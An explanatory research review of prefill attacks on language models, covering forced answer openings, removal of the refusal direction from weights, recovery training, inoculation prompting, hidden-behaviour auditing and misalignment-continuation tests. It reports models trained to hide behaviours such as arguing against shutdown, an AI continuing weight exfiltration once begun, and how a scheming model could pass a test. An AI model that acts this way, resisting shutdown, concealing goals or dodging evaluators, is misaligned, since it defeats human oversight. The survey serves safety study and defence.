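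The models' explanations also point to safety training. About half of Llama's disavowals cited its guidelines, and about half of Gemma's blamed a failure of its safety protocols. Qwen mostly said only that it hadn't intended the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this connection by removing the refusal direction, the one identified by Arditi and colleagues, from the weights of six models. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a weight matrix that adds to the model's activations, the change is

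W′ = W − r rᵀW,

after which W′ can no longer add anything along r. The recognition gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six models. In four of them, this was mainly because the models now claimed more of the harmful answers.

Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in several models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction. Some of the effect may therefore come from any damage to the weights. The clearest evidence that refusal itself matters comes from Gemma-3-27B, where the gap was 17.6 points on average after removing random directions, but 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction.

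The wording of the question also made a large difference. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not the opening was forced. The same models had readily disowned harmful answers when the question offered an accident as the alternative. They seem able to reject an answer without attributing it to anyone else.

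### Training a model to disown forced answers

Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to claim their unforced answers and disown the forced ones. They tried three methods: imitating correct replies, reinforcement learning, and DPO. They trained the models on requests from three collections and tested them on a fourth.

All three methods widened the gap in every model with 8 billion parameters or more, mainly because the models claimed more of their unforced answers as their own. The rate for forced answers stayed low. Much of what the models learned was to claim their own refusals more confidently.

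The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. On that question, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 12.7 points before training and between 0 and 5.3 points after. A model that had learned to recognise forced text should have improved on both questions, so the training probably taught it to answer one particular wording.

It also made most of the models more vulnerable to the forced openings. Harmful answers increased most in Gemma-3-27B, by 28.6 points after reinforcement learning. According to the study's main classifier, Llama-3.1-8B became safer under all three methods. According to a larger classifier, every model, including Llama-3.1-8B, became less safe under every method, except that Qwen3-32B improved by 0.9 points after reinforcement learning.

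The training rewarded only the reply to the later question, never harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training a model to comment on harmful answers can still change how it continues from a harmful opening, because it uses the same weights for both. They add that the training may have disturbed the weights that produce refusals, but they didn't test either idea. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have different side effects.

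### Which dispositions come back, and how soon?

Models return to their strong dispositions much more often than to their weak ones. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with 331 questions about ethics and about matters such as whether the model wants more power. When the inserted reasoning argued against its usual answer, Opus 4.5 resisted in 86.8% of cases, compared with 48.7% for harmless preferences. Gemini 3 Flash resisted in 66.3%, compared with 30.1%.

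Yet balanced detection accuracy for Opus 4.5 fell to 52.7%, barely above chance. When the model objected openly, it called the question loaded or described the inserted text as its own mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written the text. A model can evidently return to its own values without recognising that someone else made it depart from them.

On harmless preferences, Opus 4.5 resisted fewer than one in five forced answer openings, compared with about a third of made-up earlier answers and nearly half of the inserted reasoning. Inserted reasoning is tentative and leaves room to weigh the other option, whereas an answer opening already states a choice. The amount of inserted text can't explain this order, because the openings were the shortest of the three, yet the model resisted them least.

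A model doesn't always return to its own stance when it starts a new turn. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a fresh assistant header brought back most of Gemma-2-9B's refusals, even after a long stretch of harmful text. Opus 4.5 kept to a made-up music preference about two-thirds of the time in a new answer, after only a few sentences. The models and tasks differ, and a user who says "Got it" and asks for a final answer may encourage consistency. Still, we would expect this contrast if a model's refusals are much more firmly established than its taste in music.

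The number of words a model writes before returning to its own stance varies. In one example, Opus 4.5 had to begin by praising colour-coded folders. It finished the sentence in two words and then recommended text labels. In another, it spent several paragraphs describing the pleasures of a city weekend and then a country one before choosing the country. Wang and colleagues scored the stance each answer ended on but didn't measure how long the return took.

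Opus 4.5 usually returned to its own stance gently. It used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 62.6% of returns, and in 40.3% it drifted back at least partly without comment. Only 4.9% contained a sharp break such as "wait", the word used in budget forcing. The share with a sharp break rose to 33.0% for inserted reasoning on the ethical questions, so the model seems to break off more abruptly when it objects more strongly.

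Newer models don't necessarily resist prefills better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, although it is more robust to misuse overall. Anthropic no longer offers prefilling on its recent models, so outside researchers can repeat only the earlier-turn version of the preference test on them.

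## Does the effect generalize once a prefix is used in training?

Opus 4.5's weights stayed the same when it dropped a forced preference and returned to its own. Training on text that contains a prefix changes a model's weights, so it can affect conversations in which no prefix is forced.

To see what such training could change, split an answer to request x into an opening o and the rest r:

P(o, r | x) = P(o | x) · P(r | x, o).

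Forcing an opening at run time fixes o without changing P(o | x) or P(r | x, o). In training, researchers choose which tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. To teach a model to recover from a bad opening, they include the opening in the text but count only the tokens after it, which trains P(r | x, o). Counting the opening too would teach the model to write it. To teach a model to begin well, they count only the tokens in a good opening, which trains P(o | x).

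The same weights produce both factors, so training one can also improve or worsen the other. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues trained models to disown forced answers, most of the models became more likely to follow harmful openings.

### Recovering from a bad opening

Qi and colleagues proposed using recovery examples to make safety training deeper. Each contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Ordinary training data rarely includes this sequence.

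*Any-Depth Alignment* tested models trained in this way. The recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, when 500 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. The ordinary version refused almost none. The recovery-trained version also refused slightly fewer harmless requests with alarming wording (12.8% against 14.0%), so it hadn't just become more likely to refuse requests in general.

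But the protection weakened as the harmful text got longer. At 500 tokens, recovery-trained models refused only about 40% of requests on average. The ordinary Gemma model with a fresh assistant header refused more often at that length than the recovery-trained one did, so it evidently had a stronger tendency to refuse than recovery training brought out mid-answer.

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong goal. They found that a short harmful passage can redirect an answer even after a long refusal, so a model that refuses firmly for its first hundred tokens may still be vulnerable later. They propose finding the point in a refusal where a harmful passage would be most likely to redirect the current model, and training the model to return to refusing from there. In practice, they try random positions and keep the worst one. They report that the method is competitive against forced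 openings and several other common attacks. The clearest improvement they report is in robustness to harmful passages at random positions, which is the test most like the training.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied recovery training to written reasoning and tested it more widely. They first measured how readily reasoning models follow another model's reasoning. When four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their average rate of safe answers to 313 harmful requests fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. Reasoning from a safer model raised the smallest model's rate from 14.0% to 51.1%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 95.2% to 84.4%.

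RECAP uses reinforcement learning. For half of the safety-related prompts, the model's reasoning starts with 500 words of flawed text that supports complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The model writes the rest, and the reward depends on its final answer. The training also includes maths problems without forced openings.

The way this kind of training computes its updates helps explain why a bad opening would be useful. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and answer i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the weight

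Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R).

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If every answer to a prompt is equally good, the researchers discard the prompt because there is nothing to compare. This soon happens with a model that nearly always refuses when it writes its own opening. When the model continues from a flawed opening, some answers recover and others don't, so it still has something to learn.

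These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless, alarming requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
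| Maths problems solved | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The last two columns come from training on the same prompts, with and without the flawed openings. The row for disguised requests is the best evidence that the effect generalizes, because that test involved no forced text. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar gain on the test, scoring 77.6% with ordinary training and 91.7% with RECAP. But the transfer may be fairly narrow. Disguised requests are designed to lead a model into unsafe reasoning, so the model's own first sentences may often resemble the flawed openings from its training.

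Peng and colleagues also replaced the entire reasoning with flawed text, so the model could write only the final answer. The RECAP-trained Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. A habit of correcting its reasoning can't explain this result.

Training with flawed openings on every safety prompt made the model less safe than training with them on a moderate share, apparently because the model got too little practice at starting its own reasoning. Training with openings that contained safe reasoning was worse than training with no forced openings. The model could earn the reward by following the safe openings, so it learned little about reaching a safe answer without them.

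### Learning to write a good opening

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained reasoning models to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with the eight tokens of "Let's think about safety first", and excluded all later tokens from the loss. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 20 steps and a minute and a half, while training it to refuse directly took more than seven hours.

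They also tested the same words as a forced opening on untrained models, which allows a rare direct comparison between forcing and training:

| Model and test | Nothing added | Words forced at run time | Trained to write the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, harmful answers, StrongReject | 49.2% | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 7B, harmful answers, BeaverTails | 41.4% | 22.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 8B, harmful answers, StrongReject | 37.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
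| Llama 8B, harmful answers, BeaverTails | 36.2% | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 7B, maths problems solved | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 8B, maths problems solved | 90.4% | 80.6% | 84.0% |

Suppose that training only made the model more likely to write the opening, and that it now does so for a share q of harmful requests. If f is the rate of harmful answers with the words forced and u the rate without them, we would expect a rate of roughly

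q · f + (1 − q) · u.

This always lies between f and u, but the trained models did better than f on all four safety tests. The trained Llama scored 0.0% on StrongReject, which no value of q can give when f is 9.8% and u is 37.3%. Training on eight tokens must therefore have also changed something after the opening, even though none of those later tokens counted towards the loss. Young left out this possibility when arguing from "no gradient" to "no change".

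Part of the extra effect probably comes from repetition. The researchers trained the Llama model to write the safety phrase only at the start, but it wrote the phrase 1.7 times per answer on StrongReject and more than eight times on requests that another model had rewritten to get past its refusals. A phrase that the model repeats whenever its reasoning turns risky is much more useful than one a developer inserts once.

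The training also helped somewhat when the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a compliant opening where the safety phrase would normally go. Harmful answers fell from 18.1% to 8.6% in the Llama model and from 26.2% to 18.6% in the Qwen model. The improvement was smaller than on most other attacks, as one would expect from training that mainly affects how the reasoning begins.

The phrase also spread to harmless prompts. It appeared 0.22 times per maths problem, and the Llama model's maths score fell by more than six points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers instead trained the model to write "I think it's a harmful request", harmful answers on BeaverTails fell to 2.7%, but the maths score fell to 47.6%. In one example, the model refused to convert a sum of money. The milder phrase commits the model to very little, so the model can write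 it in a maths problem and still solve the problem.

Jeung and colleagues also forced a sentence at the end of the reasoning that began with "Wait" and told the model to think about safety. The Qwen model then gave harmful answers about 45% of the time, 30.4 percentage points more than with the forced opening and hardly better than with nothing added. The reminder apparently did little once the model had reasoned its way to an answer.

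Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, tried something similar for reasoning ability. They fine-tuned models on the first 8 to 128 tokens of the models' own solutions to maths problems, without checking whether the solutions were right. The title somewhat overstates the method, because 10% to 30% of the training examples were complete solutions.

They ignore correctness because mistakes tend to come later in a solution. They had a Qwen maths model continue many times from the first four tokens of its own solutions. It reached the right answer 85.7% of the time when those tokens came from a correct solution, and 86.1% when they came from an incorrect one.

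It is less clear why training on these openings would help. If a model draws texts r with its own probabilities P(r), and we then train it to make those texts more likely, the average gradient at the first step is

Σᵣ P(r) · ∇ log P(r) = Σᵣ ∇P(r) = ∇1 = 0.

The updates cancel out on average, so any systematic effect must come from a departure from this set-up. The researchers may have drawn openings in a way that favours likely words, which would make a model's usual openings even more common. The training prompts also included an instruction to give only a first step, and the model may have learned something from that.

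The gains are uncertain. In the best case, the Qwen maths model's average over four tests rose from 51.4% to 54.5%, but about four-fifths of that gain came from solving eight of the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead of five. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved by 4.4 points, and over half of that gain came from solving three more AIME problems.

The only test outside maths is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. All the models scored below 18%, though guessing would give 25%. Jeung and colleagues measured 54.6% on the same questions for the same distilled model before any training. The low scores probably reflect answer formats more than scientific ability, so they are weak evidence on whether the training transfers beyond maths.

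### When the extra text is in the prompt

Inoculation prompting also adds a short text during training and removes it afterwards, but the text is an instruction in the prompt rather than a forced prefix, and the model's own turn starts normally. This training can make a trait less likely to appear once the instruction is gone.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

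The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour makes it more harmful in general. Tan and colleagues found this in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples removed most of this broader harmfulness, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

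Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This fits the earlier point that training pushes less on tokens that are already probable. If the instruction raises the probability of the first Spanish word from 0.02 to 0.90, the push on its score falls from 0.98 to 0.10. Because the model already speaks Spanish when told to, training puts little pressure on it to speak Spanish in general.

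The same effect seems to have worked against Peng and colleagues when they used safe openings in training. The opening already led to a safe answer, so the model had little to learn about answering safely without it.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the same sentence as the inoculation. This inoculation worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, although the sentence has nothing to do with language. A parallel inoculation with "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capital letters, worked less well, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

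In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards, as this account predicts. They trained models on several datasets that teach bad habits. One contained code written only to pass a given test. In another, the model praised users for maths answers that were always right, and so learned to agree with wrong answers too. Across four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it later suppressed it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Unrelated instructions, such as one to answer in English, worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts isn't enough to explain the effect.

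One of Wichers and colleagues' cases fits the explanation poorly. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding problems before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. With two of the four instructions, the model even solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the output, and their measure couldn't detect that. The method is also sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective.

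Inoculation doesn't seem to keep the trait out of the weights. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers even under some benign system prompts. The paper compared these models with an untrained model and one trained on secure code.

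These models therefore still have the disposition to misbehave, but the training has tied it to certain prompts, so someone who tests only with the default prompt will probably miss it. The same could be true of any training that looks successful on the usual tests, including recovery training, though RECAP's results on several kinds of attack make it less likely for recovery training.

### Does lasting divergence mean a deeper disposition?

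In shallow alignment, the KL divergence from the base model falls off after the first few tokens, so developers who want deeper alignment might aim for a divergence that stays high. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a divergence that stayed high on harmful requests but was low on general questions, and they present this as evidence of deep alignment.

They trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, separately scoring whether the reasoning assessed the risk, whether the whole text was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful.

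A low divergence late in an answer is informative, because it means that training left those predictions almost unchanged. A high one means only that they changed. Suppose a base model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The divergence of 0.37 would be the same whether the words involved were just terms like "unsafe" and "dangerous" or words that decide whether the model helps. Before the reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a fixed sequence in which the reasoning assesses the request, identifies the risk and justifies a refusal, and the answer then refuses and suggests something safer. A base model would be unlikely to begin each of these steps unprompted, so the format alone could keep the divergence high, even if the first sentence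 had already determined whether the model would help.

What the divergence measures also depends on the text given to the two models. If the text is a refusal, the divergence mostly reflects how the trained model words refusals. If it is a harmful answer, the divergence is closer to a measure of recovery, but it doesn't show whether the trained model is more or less likely to recover. A more direct test would be to force a harmful opening and count how often the model recovers.

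Sun and colleagues' other results are better evidence that more than the wording changed. On one test, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety score raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers from 71.8% to 98.8%, but its score for recognising the risks as it reasoned only rose from 24.6% to 27.3%. With SAVeR², the model's rate of safe answers was almost the same, at 98.9%, but its reasoning score was 77.9%. But the training rewarded this kind of reasoning directly, so a higher score on new prompts is a fairly narrow form of generalization.

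The change also spread to harmless requests. Without harmless examples in the training, the model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests, compared with 4.7% before training. Adding such examples reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. The model evidently learned, in part, a broader tendency to treat requests as risky, which would also keep the divergence high throughout an answer.

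## What can a forced answer show about unforced behaviour?

A tester who uses only ordinary prompts can miss a tendency that training has tied to unusual ones. Forcing the opening of a reply is an easy way to look for such a tendency, but the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks a model whether it minds being replaced, forces the reply to begin "I would rather stay because", and gets a long argument for keeping the model. The prefix may have revealed a normally hidden tendency to resist replacement. Or the model may have no such tendency and have produced the argument only because the opening called for a reason. A prefix can also hide a tendency, since a model that often resists replacement might stop doing so after an opening that welcomes it.

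The forced answer alone can't settle which of these happened, so the tester needs controls:

| What the prefix may be doing | Control | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovering a tendency | The same prefix on a model known to lack the trait | The clean model shows the trait much less often |
| Creating the behaviour for the moment | An opposite prefix | The model argues the other side just as readily |
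| Disrupting the usual answer, whatever the words | A neutral prefix of equal length | The trait appears about as often as with the original prefix |
| Hiding a tendency | Many answers with no prefix | The trait appears more often without the prefix |

The opposite prefix is the least decisive of these controls. Claude Opus 4.5 had consistently stated harmless preferences, but it went along with most forced answer openings that contradicted them. A model that argues for whichever answer it is forced to begin with may therefore still have a preference.

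### Subtracting the prefix's own effect

Suppose a trait appears in 60% of prefixed runs on a suspect model and 45% on a clean one, and neither model shows it in a short test without the prefix. The prefix can evidently produce 45 of those 60 percentage points without any hidden tendency, so at most the other 15 reflect something particular to the suspect model.

Even those 15 points are uncertain. With 100 runs per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

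1.96 · √(0.60 · 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 · 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points either way.

The gap is also weak evidence of how often the trait appears in ordinary use. With the prefix, the odds of the trait are 1.5 for the suspect model and about 0.82 for the clean one, a ratio of 1.83. If the prefix adds the same amount to both models' log-odds, as evidence does in the belief formula from Bigelow and colleagues, this ratio also holds without the prefix. If the clean model then showed the trait in 0.1% of unforced answers, the suspect model would show it in about 0.18%. Real prefixes may not shift both models equally, but a large gap with a prefix is compatible with a tiny gap without it.

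Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran this control on real models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. One endorsed flawed reasoning, for example, and another argued against shutting down AI systems. Each had a matched control that behaved well whatever the system prompt. They then forced openings such as "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", sampled 100 continuations of each, and used another model to check them for admissions or explanations of the behaviour. The models with hidden behaviours and their controls produced these at indistinguishable rates.

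This isn't surprising, because the opening already contains the admission, and even a clean model can only complete the sentence by explaining a fault it doesn't have. The result is good evidence against relying on forced confessions. It is weaker evidence about prefixes that don't presuppose the answer, or that elicit the behaviour itself rather than talk about it.

Kane and colleagues distinguished models with a hidden bad behaviour from controls by fine-tuning each model on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only 5% of its parameters. After this training, the models that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls. Updating too many parameters removed the difference, because then any model could learn the behaviour.

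### Counting unforced answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, define the quantity that a forced answer measures. It is ψ(o), the probability that an answer beginning with o ends in a target event A, such as a harmful answer. As in the earlier example with two branches, the unforced rate is a sum over all openings, so a single opening gives only a lower bound:

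P(A) ≥ P(o) · ψ(o).

If a model writes the opening once in a million answers without being forced, and shows the trait in 60% of answers that begin with it, then the unforced rate of the trait is at least 0.6 in a million. The true rate could be thousands of times higher if other openings also lead to the trait.

Finding that rate by direct sampling takes many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 unforced answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

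At this scale, a judge model that wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests. Olmo's much lower total suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74.0%, unless the judge does worse on Llama's answers.

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper method. They steer the model towards harmful answers, sample from the steered model, and correct for the steering:

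estimated rate = (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) is the normal model's probability of writing answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the steered model's, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that steering made a thousand times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

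A tester can't correct for a forced prefix in the same way. The method works only if q gives some probability to every answer the normal model could write, and forcing an opening gives a probability of zero to every answer that starts differently. For answers that start with the forced opening, p/q is P(o), so the formula returns P(o) · ψ(o), which is the lower bound again.

Liu and colleagues sample a batch of answers from the original model without steering it. At intervals, they copy the partial answers that seem most likely to lead to the rare event and drop some of the others. They adjust the weight of each copy so that the final estimate is right on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to as many as a thousand times more queries.

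Sampling more answers to the same prompts won't reveal a behaviour that depends on a prompt nobody has tried. The models that Kane and colleagues trained would show no sign of such behaviour under the wrong system prompt, however many answers testers sampled, which is one reason they still use forced openings.

### Secrets that the prefix doesn't contain

A forced answer is much better evidence when it includes specific information that the prefix could not have supplied. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. There were three settings:

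- Taboo: the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Secret Side Constraint: the prompt includes an encoded instruction, for instance to reply in Polish, which the model follows without revealing it.
- User Gender: the model gives advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, and claims not to know the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. It succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and for gender when the audited model was forced to begin its reply with "My secret is:" or to write the user's next message.

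Random guesses about gender would be right about half the time, and so would a prefix that pushed every model towards "female", because the researchers tested both female and male versions. The right answers must therefore have come largely from what each model had learned. The encoded instruction is slightly weaker evidence because the auditor had five guesses and the original model could decode some of these instructions before the training.

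Forced openings did poorly on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the training, which strongly suppressed the secret word in English. They had more success when they also asked for the word in another language. So when a prefix fails to draw out a secret, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that conceal things even though the researchers did not train them to. Qwen3 models often refuse or give false answers about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen protests. The researchers asked two of these models 90 such questions and checked the answers against facts from an uncensored model. When they forced the answers to begin with a natural opening that only rephrased the question, the models refused less and stated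 more true facts. Forcing words into the user's turn made the answers less honest.

Casademunt and colleagues also filled the context with 16 earlier questions that the model had answered truthfully. This worked well at making its answers more honest, but random chat unrelated to truthfulness also made them notably more honest. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any conversation in the context. Testing a neutral opening could show whether much of the prefills' benefit also comes from having any prefill at all.

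When an answer with a forced opening contains a true fact about Tiananmen, it shows that the model has learned the fact. It doesn't show that the model tends to include the fact without the forced opening, and the unforced answers often leave it out.

### When the tester doesn't know what to look for

In these experiments, the testers knew what kind of secret or behaviour they wanted to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether prefilling helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They trained each of several copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

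Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. They collected prompts and forced openings that had led to confessions, then rewrote the replies to remove the confession. One version of the training only taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and the other also penalised the original confessions. The researchers used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the models to conceal it, which produced 56 models in total.

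The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right:

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% each |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
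| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling added nothing when the auditor wrote the openings itself. The auditor often forced words that the audited model would probably have written anyway. When a helper model wrote many varied openings and ran them all, success rose by 16 points. The three tools with a helper also did better than any tool that reads or changes a model's activations.

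These gains came mostly from the models trained on documents. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 points for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the harsher training. That training had included forced openings, so part of the reason may be that the models had learned to resist the method being tested.

*AuditBench* measures how well a tool suggests hypotheses. It can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a clean model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. False leads are a risk, since models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have. In two successful audits that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, the auditor took a clue from a tool and then checked it with ordinary prompts. Testers could use forced openings in the same way.

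### Starting a model partway through

Misalignment-continuation tests force much more than an opening. They give a model a long record in which it appears to have already begun doing something seriously wrong, and check whether it carries on. In their study of prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues used 500 artificial records of AI agents sabotaging research, copying out model weights or accessing data without permission. They cut each record just before one of the later bad actions and let the tested model write the next message. (Kirk and colleagues have since developed a similar test.)

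GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most likely to say openly that the earlier actions were wrong, and did so in about 48% of cases. Most models did so in fewer than 10%.

Continuing shows that a model is susceptible to a bad start, which is different from a tendency to make one. The chance of misconduct that begins and continues is

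P(begins) · P(continues | has begun),

and the test estimates only the second factor. A model that never starts to sabotage anything and one that starts in every tenth task could both continue 24% of the planted records, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Even the second factor is uncertain, because another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the records, and a model might respond differently to a bad start of its own.

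Susceptibility to prefills and unforced risky behaviour can also change in opposite directions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6 but takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative.

Susceptibility is still worth measuring, because a model that has drifted into misconduct does less damage if it notices and stops. Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Opus 4 would generally keep trying to copy itself out once it believed it had started, and described this as deferring too much to a past instance of itself.

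Stopping is ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues point out that a model might stop because it tends to return to good behaviour, has become better at recognising wrongdoing, can tell that the record isn't its own, or suspects a test. When they asked Opus 4.5 afterwards whether it had produced the earlier messages, it answered "not me" for 88% of the records.

That doesn't establish that Opus 4.5 stopped because it recognised the text as inserted. The question came after the continuation and mentioned prefill attacks, and on ethical questions the same model usually returned to its own view without identifying the inserted text as foreign. There was also no comparison with serious misconduct that the model had begun itself, which is hard to obtain, so nobody knows how often it would disown that too. A useful check would compare how often a model stops on records it attributes to itself and on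 records it disowns, with bad actions as similar as possible.

Wang and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would find the test hard to pass consistently, because it would have to stop whenever the record was planted, carry on whenever the misconduct was its own, and never confuse the two. But a model that planned to misbehave could pass the test just by stopping whenever the record was planted. It would need the other two skills only to carry out its plans afterwards without giving itself away.
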